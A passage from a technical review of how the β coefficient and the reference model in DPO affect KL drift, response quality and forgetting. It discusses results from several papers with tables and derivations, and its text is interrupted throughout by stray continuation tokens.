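A training run approaches that margin in steps, and the size of each step depends on the weight βσ(−βΔ), which starts at β/2. For a pair with a single label, two common values of β give these weights:

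| Margin Δ (nats) | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 31 | 0.0043 | 0.0042 |
| 60 | 0.00025 | 0.0035 |
| 100 | 0.0000045 | 0.0027 |

At first, the gradient weight with β = 0.1 is ten times the weight with β = 0.01. The two weights are equal at a margin of about 31 nats, and at 100 nats the weight with β = 0.01 is about 600 times the other. If one pair trains alone, in very small steps and with the same learning rate for both values, the run with β = 0.01 has the smaller margin until both margins reach about 46 nats, and the larger one after that. Which β moves the policy further therefore depends on when training stops.

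β also determines how strong a preference a given margin stands for, since σ(βΔ) is the predicted share of annotators who choose the preferred response. A margin of 10 nats predicts 73% agreement at β = 0.1 and 99.995% at β = 1. Kruzhilov writes the DPO coefficient as the KL weight divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. Preference data can only reveal this ratio, so a given β could mean a strong penalty with noisy annotators or a weak penalty with consistent ones.

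### The largest drift comes at an intermediate β

To measure the combined effect, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences collected by Nvidia, with β between 0.0005 and 0.3. Every run used the same learning rate and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each parameter by its gradient times the learning rate. The initial gradient was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range, as the formula predicts.

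The next table gives the reverse KL and the average margin on held-out data for some of the runs. The last column multiplies the margin by β:

| β | Reverse KL (nats per token) | Average Δ (nats) | βΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 1.2 |
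| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 3.7 |

The drift peaks at a β of about 0.0025, where the KL is 1 nat per token, which would add up to 300 nats over a 300-token response. Above the peak, a larger β means less drift, as most descriptions say. Kruzhilov gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the standard range for DPO, all of which is above the peak. Below the peak, a smaller β means less drift, and the policy trained with β = 0.0005 ended closer to the reference than one trained with β = 0.075, whose KL was 0.066.

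The order of the runs also changed during training. The run with β = 0.01 was ahead of the one with β = 0.002 at first, but after the third epoch the run with β = 0.002 had the larger gradient and KL.

The last column helps explain why a higher β can seem to push the policy further from the reference model. It shows βΔ, which training code commonly logs as the reward margin. In this table, βΔ rises with β even though the policy moves less. Someone who looked only at βΔ would conclude that β = 0.3 had the strongest effect, although it produced the smallest drift.

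Even without the factor of β, the margin is only a rough guide to the KL. The runs with β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 reached almost the same average margin, 28 and 29 nats, but the run with β = 0.001 had nearly three times the KL.

### Where training stops

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a stopping tolerance, τ. Once a pair's weight falls below τ, further updates are too weak to matter because of noise, a falling learning rate or the end of the run. Setting βσ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

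$$\Delta_{\text{stop}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau$$

If β is at most 2τ, the initial weight of β/2 does not exceed the tolerance, so the formula predicts no movement. For larger β, the logarithm increases while the factor 1/β shrinks. Setting the derivative of the margin to zero, with $v=\beta/\tau-1$, gives $\log v=1+1/v$. The solution is $v\approx3.59$, so the margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ.

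In the HelpSteer3 runs, the observed peak implies a τ of about 0.0006. At that value, the formula gives a margin of 424 nats at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. The measured averages were roughly a third of these predictions, but they rose and fell in a similar way. Fitting τ to the whole curve, with its height left free, gave 0.00064. Both estimates of τ come from the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

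The formula also wrongly predicts no movement below β = 0.0012, since the run with β = 0.001 drifted by 0.35 nats per token. Its threshold is for a single pair, so it leaves out most of what happens in a real run, where the gradients of different pairs interact and change over time.

Limited training time produces a peak even without a threshold. In the one-pair model, the margin after a fixed amount of training is largest for the β that brings βΔ to exactly 2. That β is proportional to one over the square root of the training time, so four times as much training halves it. The peak near 0.0025 in these runs should therefore shift with the learning rate and the number of epochs.

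### What AdamW changes

Most language-model training uses AdamW instead of SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so a factor that multiplies every gradient mostly cancels. With $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ for the running averages of the gradient and its square after taking out the factor β, and η for the learning rate, the update is

$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta\hat m}{\beta\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon/\beta}$$

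The constant ϵ, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. β affects the size of the first steps only when it is so small that ϵ/β is comparable to the typical gradient. Kruzhilov estimated from training logs that ϵ halves the initial step when β is about $6.5\times10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and about $1.1\times10^{-5}$ for a Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the policy stayed near the reference when β was $10^{-6}$ or less and learned clearly when β was $10^{-3}$.

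With AdamW, a small β does keep the model from moving, but only when β is thousands of times below the usual settings. At ordinary values, the first steps are about equally large whatever β is, and a smaller β then lets the margin grow larger before the gradient weight fades. The usual description of β therefore fits AdamW much better than it fits SGD.

The same division can weaken the fading. If the weights on most pairs shrink together, AdamW gradually adjusts to the smaller gradients and enlarges the steps again. Pairs with large margins still lose influence relative to the others, but fading slows the whole run less than it would under SGD.

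### Matching losses and different distances

To compare runs with nearly the same loss, Kruzhilov trained pairs of models with SGD, giving the smaller β a proportionally larger learning rate. The results after six epochs were:

| Data and model | β | Validation loss | Reverse KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 | 0.521 | 0.81 |
| | 0.02 | 0.522 | 0.28 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 | 0.662 | 0.72 |
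| | 0.03 | 0.659 | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 0.583 | 0.085 |
| | 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.008 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 | 0.661 | 4.06 |
| | 0.015 | 0.659 | 1.33 |

The validation losses in the first three comparisons were close from the first epoch. On HH-RLHF they differed by up to 0.03 during training. The tenfold ratio on HelpSteer3 is uncertain because the KL at β = 0.1 was so small that one earlier estimate was negative.

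If two runs have the same βΔ, the run with half the β has twice the margin Δ. For small changes to a policy, the KL grows with the square of the change, so doubling the margin should roughly quadruple the KL. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, the ratio between the two runs' KLs was between 2.9 and 4.1 throughout training.

The UltraFeedback policy that had drifted further also scored lower on two benchmarks. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with another Qwen model as the judge, was 48.6%, compared with 62.4% for the other policy. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions, it scored 78.2% and the other policy scored 79.8%. These differences can't be attributed to β alone, because the learning rates differed too.

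Choosing β by the lowest validation loss is therefore a mistake. Kruzhilov recommends dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant, which leaves the optimum unchanged but stops β from multiplying the gradient. This makes β and the learning rate easier to tune separately. Over eight pairs of runs with matched step sizes, benchmark scores for the new and old losses did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

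These measurements also contradict Lambert's statement that DPO has a static KL distance set by β. At β = 0.05, the Qwen3-4B policy in the table drifted by 0.085 nats per token, while the smaller summarisation model that Song and colleagues trained with DPO drifted by at least 0.85. Even with a single model and dataset, the KL changes during training even though β is fixed.

### β and the quality of responses

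Measured quality often peaks at a moderate β. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two models with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and scored them with AlpacaEval 2. They also measured how often the Mistral policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one on held-out pairs:

| β | Mistral score | Tülu 2 score | Pairs Mistral orders correctly |
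|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate text | 70.4% |

Both models did best with a β below the 0.1 used in earlier recipes, but 0.005 was too small for either. At β = 0.005, the Mistral policy was best at ordering pairs of existing responses but wrote worse responses than at any other setting, so larger margins on the existing responses were no longer improving the ones it wrote.

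Liu and colleagues also compared token probabilities before and after training. With a smaller β, more tokens had very large changes in probability. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token lost the most probability, and it lost more when β was small, so responses generally became longer. They concluded that constraining whole responses does not prevent extreme changes to individual tokens. These 2024 results are for token probabilities, not the KL of whole responses, but the KL that Kruzhilov measured in 2026 also rose as β fell through most of this range.

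Pollanen reports a much sharper dependence on β in three other 7B models, each trained for 200 steps. With Mistral-7B, the average score on three logic questions was positive at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 and negative at every other value, including 0.009. Some signs changed with a different random seed. With so few questions and such unstable scores, the cluster of positive scores in this narrow range could easily be noise.

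In a second experiment, Pollanen trained policies at β = 0.02 for 200 steps and then at β = 0.01 for another 200. These policies did worse on logic than policies trained only at β = 0.01 for 200 steps. Pollanen concludes that training at a high β does damage that lowering β afterwards cannot undo. But the policies trained at both values also had twice as much training, so the extra steps may explain some or all of the difference.

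### Overoptimisation

Quality can rise and then fall as a policy moves away from the reference. In RLHF, researchers call this reward overoptimisation, because the policy exploits errors in the reward model. In 2024 Rafailov and co-workers looked for it in methods that train directly on preference pairs. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025), they found that performance first improved and then declined as the KL increased during training, across DPO and its variants.

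DPO has no separate reward model, but errors in its implicit reward can have the same effect as errors in a separate one. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, DPO's win rate fell with longer training, which fits this pattern.

A win rate alone is therefore a poor basis for comparing two methods, because the winning model may simply have moved further from the reference. It is fairer to train models with each method at several values of β and plot quality against KL, to see which method gives better responses at the same distance from the reference.

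### Adaptive β and updated references

Several methods change β or the reference during training. β-DPO (Junkang Wu et al., 2024) adjusts β for each batch, raising it when the batch has large margins. TR-DPO (Alexey Gorbatovski et al., 2024) updates the reference, either by replacing it with the current policy at intervals or by gradually mixing in the policy's parameters.

Replacing the reference with the current policy resets every margin to zero and returns the weight on each pair to half its maximum. The policy can then move again in directions where the gradient had faded. If it gains 20 nats of margin before each of five updates, the margin relative to the latest reference never exceeds 20, but the margin relative to the original model reaches 100. Gorbatovski and co-workers motivate the updates by the loss becoming flat at large margins, which does not establish whether more movement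 helps.

ε-DPO, a method from Lee and colleagues, chooses β separately for each pair. It estimates how the policy would rank the two responses if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. If the smaller value would give the chosen response better odds and the larger value worse odds, the method uses the smaller value for that pair. In the opposite case it uses the larger one, and otherwise it leaves β the same. The average of these values over the batch becomes the β for the next step.

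The estimates need no extra training run, because the optimal policies for different values of β are closely related. If $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum for β, the optimum for β/λ satisfies

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\beta(y\mid x)^{\lambda}$$

A λ slightly above 1 extends the change from the reference a little, and a λ slightly below 1 undoes a little of it. ε-DPO applies this to each token's logits and treats the current policy as if it were already optimal. That assumption is poor early in training, and Lee and colleagues suspect this is why large adjustments hurt performance at first.

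For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, they give these win rates on two chat benchmarks:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | not given |
| TR-DPO, reference replaced at intervals | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, reference updated gradually | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 36.7% |

Lee and colleagues copied every figure except their own from earlier papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Their comparison of quality and KL is better evidence. They trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with DPO, ε-DPO and both versions of TR-DPO, using β values from 0.01 to 0.5. TR-DPO moved further from the original reference than the other two methods and did not match ε-DPO's win rate at the same KL. ε-DPO also reached a higher best win rate than DPO. Gemma-2-2B is small and the judge was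 a small ranking model, so the result needs confirmation with larger models and other judges.

β-DPO and ε-DPO make nearly opposite choices. β-DPO uses a larger β when margins are large, on the view that such pairs teach the model little. In the analysis of Lee and colleagues, the pairs for which ε-DPO would lower β had larger margins on average than those for which it would raise β. Both methods reported gains over DPO, which suggests that changing β during training can help but leaves the right rule open.

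β-DPO performed badly in a later reproduction. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 and used a reward model to compare several methods with DPO. β-DPO won only 8.7% of its comparisons, and its responses were more than twice as long as DPO's. They had not fully retuned the baselines, so the result mostly shows that β-DPO can fail badly with unsuitable settings.

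None of these methods uses the KL on the policy's own responses, as PPO does when it adjusts β, so they would not detect a policy that shifts toward responses that are not in the data.

### A different model as the reference

Like Pan and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tried references other than the starting model. They used two stronger models. Mistral scored 16.3 on AlpacaEval 2 with its own starting model as the reference, 20.3 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and 15.4 with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Tülu 2, which derives from Llama 2, scored 10.5 with its own starting model, 11.2 with the Llama 3 reference, and 7.9 with the Mistral reference, which was below its score before DPO.

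The results suggest that a stronger reference helps when it resembles the model in training, but two models and two references are too few to establish this. The best β with a suitable stronger reference was 1.0, far above the 0.01 or 0.02 that worked best when the starting model was the reference. A large β makes the loss change sharply around the reference's log-odds, so training mainly teaches the policy to match or exceed the stronger model's preference on each pair.

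### Training without a reference

The plainest way to remove the reference is to delete its log-odds from the loss. Liu and colleagues tried this on Mistral. They also tried the starting model with the prompt removed as the reference, so that it measured how likely a response was as ordinary text. They tuned β separately for each loss:

| Reference in the loss | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 score | Average length |
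|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.3 | 359 |
| Starting model without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.6 | 389 |
| None | 100 | 12.8 | 745 |

Before training, the model averaged 205 on the same length measure. Training without a reference made its responses more than three times as long. One likely reason is that a long response usually has a lower total probability than a short one. The policy must overcome that difference to make a long chosen response more likely than a short rejected one, and it can easily do so by making the end of a response less likely. A reference has the same bias towards short responses, so subtracting its log-odds removes much of the problem. Even a reference that wasn't given the prompt kept responses close to DPO's length.

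A best β of 100 also makes sense when the loss has no reference model. At that value, the weight on a pair falls to about 1% of its starting level once the log-odds favour the chosen response by 0.05 nats, so training on a pair nearly stops soon after the chosen response becomes the more likely one. With DPO's usual β of 0.1, training would continue to widen the gap until the chosen response was many thousands of times more likely than the rejected one.

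SimPO, which Yu Meng and co-workers introduced in 2024, handles length directly. It replaces each response's total log-probability with the average per token and includes a target γ for the gap:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Meng and co-workers reported length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO with a Llama 3 model. With a Mistral model, the rates were 32.1% for SimPO and 26.8% for DPO.

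Later results are less consistent. In Khorasani and colleagues' HelpSteer3 experiments, SimPO beat DPO in 58.9% of comparisons on 800 prompts with the 8B model and 51.2% with a 1B model, the latter within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, the 8B SimPO policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.4% for the 8B DPO policy. In the 8B comparison, SimPO's responses were on average 3% shorter than DPO's, so length normalisation appears to have prevented the lengthening that Liu and colleagues saw.

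Khorasani and colleagues also tested a loss that keeps the reference model, divides each log-ratio by the length of the response and sets larger targets for stronger preferences. It won 56.6% of comparisons with DPO and scored 17.8% on AlpacaEval. SimPO did slightly better against DPO but worse on AlpacaEval. All of these figures come from a single training seed, so it remains unclear whether a reference model improves quality once the loss accounts for length.

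Good win rates do not show that a policy stayed near its starting point. SimPO's loss compares only the two responses in a pair, so both can become much less likely without changing the loss, as in DPO. The target γ only softly limits the gap between them, and the loss does not depend on how likely either response was before training.

### Other limits on drift

DPO itself stops depending on the reference model as β approaches zero. If the loss is first divided by β, as Kruzhilov recommends, it approaches −Δ/2 plus a constant. The reference log-odds are then also constant, so they don't affect the gradient, and the weight on each pair never decreases. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with this rescaled loss, using Adam, a close relative of AdamW. The run with β = 0 was less stable than those with a positive β. It and the run with β = 0.002, whose pair weights decrease very slowly,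 were among the fastest to change.

That loss sets no finite margin, but the optimiser and its settings limit how far the policy moves. With SGD, the size of each step is proportional to the learning rate. With Adam or AdamW, a single step usually changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, so 22,890 steps at $5\times10^{-7}$ can shift it by roughly 0.01 at most. Decaying the learning rate to zero or stopping after one epoch reduces the total further. Gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's overall size, mainly restrains SGD, because AdamW rescales the gradient afterwards.

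These limits apply whether or not the loss contains a reference, so a small KL after DPO could be due to a low learning rate rather than the log-ratio. Separating the two effects would require varying the reference or β while holding the optimiser's steps fixed, and measuring the KL each time.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) may also limit how far a model moves from its reference. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them, which restricts the kinds of change that training can make. Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs trained only 33 million parameters of a model with about 4 billion. But restricted changes can still have large effects. All of Kruzhilov's runs used LoRA, including the HH-RLHF run that ended 4 nats per token from its reference.

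## Whether the log-ratio prevents forgetting

*Surgical Post-Training* (Lin and Han, 2026) provides the strongest experimental evidence that the log-ratio prevents forgetting. Lin and Han trained a model on the same corrected mathematics solutions with several methods. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model worse at following instructions, while DPO and a version of SFT that uses the log-ratio did not.

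### Training on corrected solutions

Lin and Han gave mathematics problems to Qwen3-8B and kept the solutions with wrong answers. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, correct the faulty steps and leave the rest of each solution in Qwen's style. They discarded corrections that were still wrong or that changed too much of the text. This left about 4,000 pairs, with the correction as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

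They compared three ways of training on these pairs:

- SFT+ is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the corrected solutions.
- DPO uses both solutions in each pair.
- Reward-SFT uses only the corrected solution, like SFT+, but puts its log-ratio through the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reward-SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)\big)\big]$$

Reward-SFT serves as a control. If DPO protects earlier abilities because it trains on rejected responses, Reward-SFT should forget as much as SFT+ does.

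The model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only after SFT+. It was 83.0% before training, 80.0% after SFT+, 84.7% after DPO and 83.7% after Reward-SFT. Lin and Han concluded that the log-ratio was the decisive factor in preventing forgetting.

Their own method, SPoT, also uses log-ratios but scores the two responses separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPoT-BCE}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

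Unlike the DPO loss, SPoT-BCE has a term that rises whenever the chosen response becomes less likely. A second version, SPoT-BCO, subtracts a running average of the implicit rewards from each reward, so that the gradient on the chosen responses fades later. The table gives percentages for all five methods:

| Training | Mathematics, six tests | GPQA-Diamond | Connect4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
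| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| SFT+ | 50.5 | 47.3 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward-SFT | 45.3 | 49.2 | 35.2 | 83.7 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 48.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| SPoT-BCE | 51.5 | 49.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
| SPoT-BCO | 52.1 | 46.8 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions. In the Connect4 test, the model must find winning moves in newly generated board positions, so it cannot have memorised them.

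SPoT-BCO is the best evidence for Lin and Han's view, because it raised mathematics scores by 5.3 points without lowering the IFEval score. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT+ lowered the IFEval score from 73.6% to 68.6%, while SPoT lowered it only to 73.2% and raised mathematics scores slightly more.

### The Elastic Tether

To explain the result, Lin and Han compare two gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reward-SFT}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

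The SFT and Reward-SFT gradients push the same response in the same direction, but the Reward-SFT gradient has a weight that shrinks as the response becomes more likely. Lin and Han call this weight, σ(−βℓ), the Elastic Tether. It starts at one half, when they describe the tether as slack, and approaches zero as the implicit reward grows and the tether becomes taut. At an implicit reward of 10, the weight is about 0.000045, or 1/22,000 of the constant weight of 1 in SFT.

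This factor never becomes negative, so it can't pull the policy back toward the reference. As in DPO with a single label, the push only gets weaker, and this happens late, when the policy is already far from the reference. Lin and Han used β = 0.1, so an implicit reward of 10 means a log-ratio of 100 nats, which makes the response about $10^{43}$ times likelier than under the reference.

The SFT gradient shrinks when the model has nearly learned a response, although Lin and Han also argue that it stays just as strong. The factor in front of the gradient is constant, but for a token with a probability of 99%, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is only 0.01. SFT can still raise a response's log-probability much further than Reward-SFT before it slows down. In a sample of the corrected solutions, the starting model's average perplexity was 1.60, or about 0.47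 nats per token. At that perplexity, SFT could gain up to 235 nats on a 500-token solution before every token was certain, while the Reward-SFT weight falls to a tenth of its starting value after a gain of 29 nats. The training curves fit this account, since the implicit reward of the corrected solutions levelled off under Reward-SFT and kept rising under SFT+.

### Early stopping or a KL constraint

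Lin and Han describe the tether as an "automatic, sample-wise early stopping mechanism", which is a better description than a KL constraint. The reference is the starting model, so a solution's log-ratio is how much its log-probability has risen since training began. To calculate this, Reward-SFT needs to store only one number per solution, its initial log-probability. The solution's weight does not depend on the probabilities the policy assigns to other responses, including responses to IFEval prompts.

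SFT+ may therefore have forgotten more because it trained harder on each solution. Stopping SFT+ once the corrected solutions had gained as much probability as they do under Reward-SFT would test this. The IFEval score fell steadily during SFT+ training, so an earlier checkpoint would have kept more of it, though it might also have improved less in mathematics. Another control would be a loss that fades at a threshold unrelated to the reference, such as an average token probability of 80%. If that loss preserved the IFEval score as well as Reward-SFT does, the reference would be unnecessary for preventing this forgetting.

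Lin and Han ran neither control. They also did not report the KL divergence on the trained models' own responses, so it is unknown whether the models that kept their IFEval scores were closer to the starting model.

The learning rates also differed, which complicates the comparison. For Qwen3-8B, SFT+ used a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and SPoT used $1\times10^{-6}$, and the Llama runs had the same fivefold difference. Lin and Han give no rate for DPO or Reward-SFT. If those two methods used SPoT's rate, SFT+ took larger steps than the other three from the start, before any weight had shrunk.

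An additional experiment in the same paper suggests that the fading of DPO's gradient weight matters more for preventing forgetting than the presence of a reference model. IFEval fell to 81.5% when DPO was combined with a supervised term. The loss still contained the log-ratio, but the supervised term kept changing the model after DPO's gradient weight had faded.

DPO also limits unwanted changes on these data in another way. The two solutions in a pair are identical until the first correction, so the push to raise the probability of those shared tokens exactly cancels the push to lower it. Training then concentrates on the text from the first correction onwards. Reward-SFT has no rejected response, so this cancellation cannot explain its result, but it may have contributed to the results of DPO and SPoT.

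### How much the models learned

A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, so a fair comparison requires similar gains on the new task. DPO gained only 0.1 points in mathematics and Reward-SFT lost 1.5, while SFT+ gained 3.7. Lin and Han attribute Reward-SFT's poor result to the overlap between the correction and the wrong solution in each pair. Because the two share most of their tokens, raising the probability of the correction also raises that of the wrong solution.

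DPO and Reward-SFT both roughly tripled the model's Connect4 score, which SFT+ raised by only 3.2 points. So despite the small gains, weak training does not fully explain the retention under DPO and Reward-SFT.

The SPoT results are more direct evidence against the objection, since both versions gained more in mathematics than SFT+ did. But SPoT differs from SFT+ in its use of log-ratios, its use of rejected solutions and its learning rate, so the comparison can't show which difference protected the IFEval scores. Retention also varied between tests. SPoT-BCO's score on GPQA-Diamond fell by 2.1 points, slightly more than SFT+'s. Lin and Han expected SPoT-BCO to drift further than SPoT-BCE because its gradient fades later, and its lower scores on IFEval and GPQA-Diamond are consistent with this. Their error estimates cover variation from repeated sampling of one trained model, but not variation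 between training runs.

Changing the data had a large effect even with the same loss. Lin and Han trained SPoT-BCO on 2,000 of Gemini's own solutions instead of 2,000 corrections of Qwen's:

| Training data | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 48.9 | 83.0 |
| 2,000 corrected Qwen solutions | 49.0 | 49.8 | 84.1 |
| 2,000 Gemini solutions | 44.1 | 42.6 | 82.6 |

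Training on Gemini's solutions lowered GPQA-Diamond by 6.3 points, so the log-ratio did not protect the model's scientific abilities when the data came from a different model. IFEval fell by only 0.4 points, which is the result the paper emphasises.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Lin and Han say that their results contradict recent work suggesting that KL divergence does not reduce forgetting. One of the two papers they cite, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), found KL divergence to be the best predictor of forgetting.

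Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using SFT and GRPO with dozens of combinations of settings. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier abilities than the SFT models, even though none of the GRPO runs had a KL penalty.

To find out why, they needed a task small enough for hundreds of runs. They first trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit was a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different policies could solve the digit task perfectly. They measured forgetting on the clothing images and compared it with the forward KL from the starting network on the digit task. A quadratic function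 of the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Reverse KL explained 93%, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

*GFT* (2026) reports the same ordering for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. SFT had the largest KL divergence and forgot the most, while GRPO stayed close to the starting model and forgot little.

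On-policy training tends to find a solution with a small KL because it reweights responses that the policy already gives. In the earlier example, the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the first is wrong and the other two are right, removing the wrong answer and keeping the right ones in proportion gives the policy (0, 0.8, 0.2). Its reverse KL is 0.69 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. SFT on demonstrations that always give the third answer leads to (0, 0, 1), which is also always right but has a reverse KL of 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the closest correct policy.

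DPO on a fixed pair has no such tendency. If the pair prefers the third answer to the first, and each answer has its own logit, the policy moves towards (0, 0, 1) as SFT does. At β = 0.1, by the time the weight on the pair has halved, the policy gives the third answer 98% of the time and its reverse KL is 2.20 nats.

Training on fixed data doesn't have to cause forgetting, though. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would solve the task with the least KL, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting as reinforcement learning did. Neither SFT loss included a reference model.

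*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that forgetting under SFT depends on how well the demonstrations suit the model. After SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen model.

### The contrastive method in RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning retains more because it learns from wrong responses or because it learns from its own. They trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

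| | Learns from correct responses only | Learns from correct and incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current policy | REINFORCE with no penalty for wrong answers | GRPO |
| Fixed responses from other models | SFT | SimPO |

The two methods that used the policy's own responses forgot less and had a smaller KL at the same accuracy. SimPO behaved like SFT.

It would be easy to read this as a result about DPO, which also learns from fixed pairs. But SimPO has no reference model. The version that Shenfeld and colleagues used was

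$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta-1)\big]$$

where $m_\theta$ is the policy's log-odds of the correct response over the incorrect one. They did not train a model with DPO, so the experiment leaves open whether adding the reference log-odds would have reduced forgetting.

It partly provides the control missing from Lin and Han's study, because this loss reduces the weight on a pair without using a reference model. The weight falls to 1% of its maximum once the log-odds favour the correct response by 5.6 nats. The model still forgot about as much as under SFT, so reducing the weight is not always enough to prevent forgetting.

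But the weight fades at a different point than in DPO. If the starting model's log-odds for a pair are −50, this loss keeps nearly full weight on the pair until the log-odds have risen by about 50 nats. In DPO, the weight on the same pair starts to fade with the first step, because it depends on how far the log-odds have moved from their starting value. A reference might therefore help by supplying each pair's starting log-odds to the loss. The data also differed, with Shenfeld and colleagues using responses from other models and Lin and Han using edited versions of the model's own responses.

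### Forgetting without a KL penalty

In *Retaining by Doing*, the second paper that Lin and Han cite, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). For each task, they measured the average change in scores on the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points and lowered the other scores by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and left the other scores almost unchanged.

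Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs without the KL penalty to test whether it was preventing forgetting. Gains and losses were similar to those with the penalty, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. This suggests that in most of these runs, something other than the explicit KL penalty prevented forgetting.

Chen and colleagues point instead to training on the policy's own responses. But SFT on correct responses that the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. When they generated new responses at the start of each epoch, SFT reached similar or higher accuracy on the target task with little or no forgetting. In Lin and Han's experiment, SFT on Qwen3-8B's own correct solutions caused milder forgetting, lowering its IFEval score to 81.5%.

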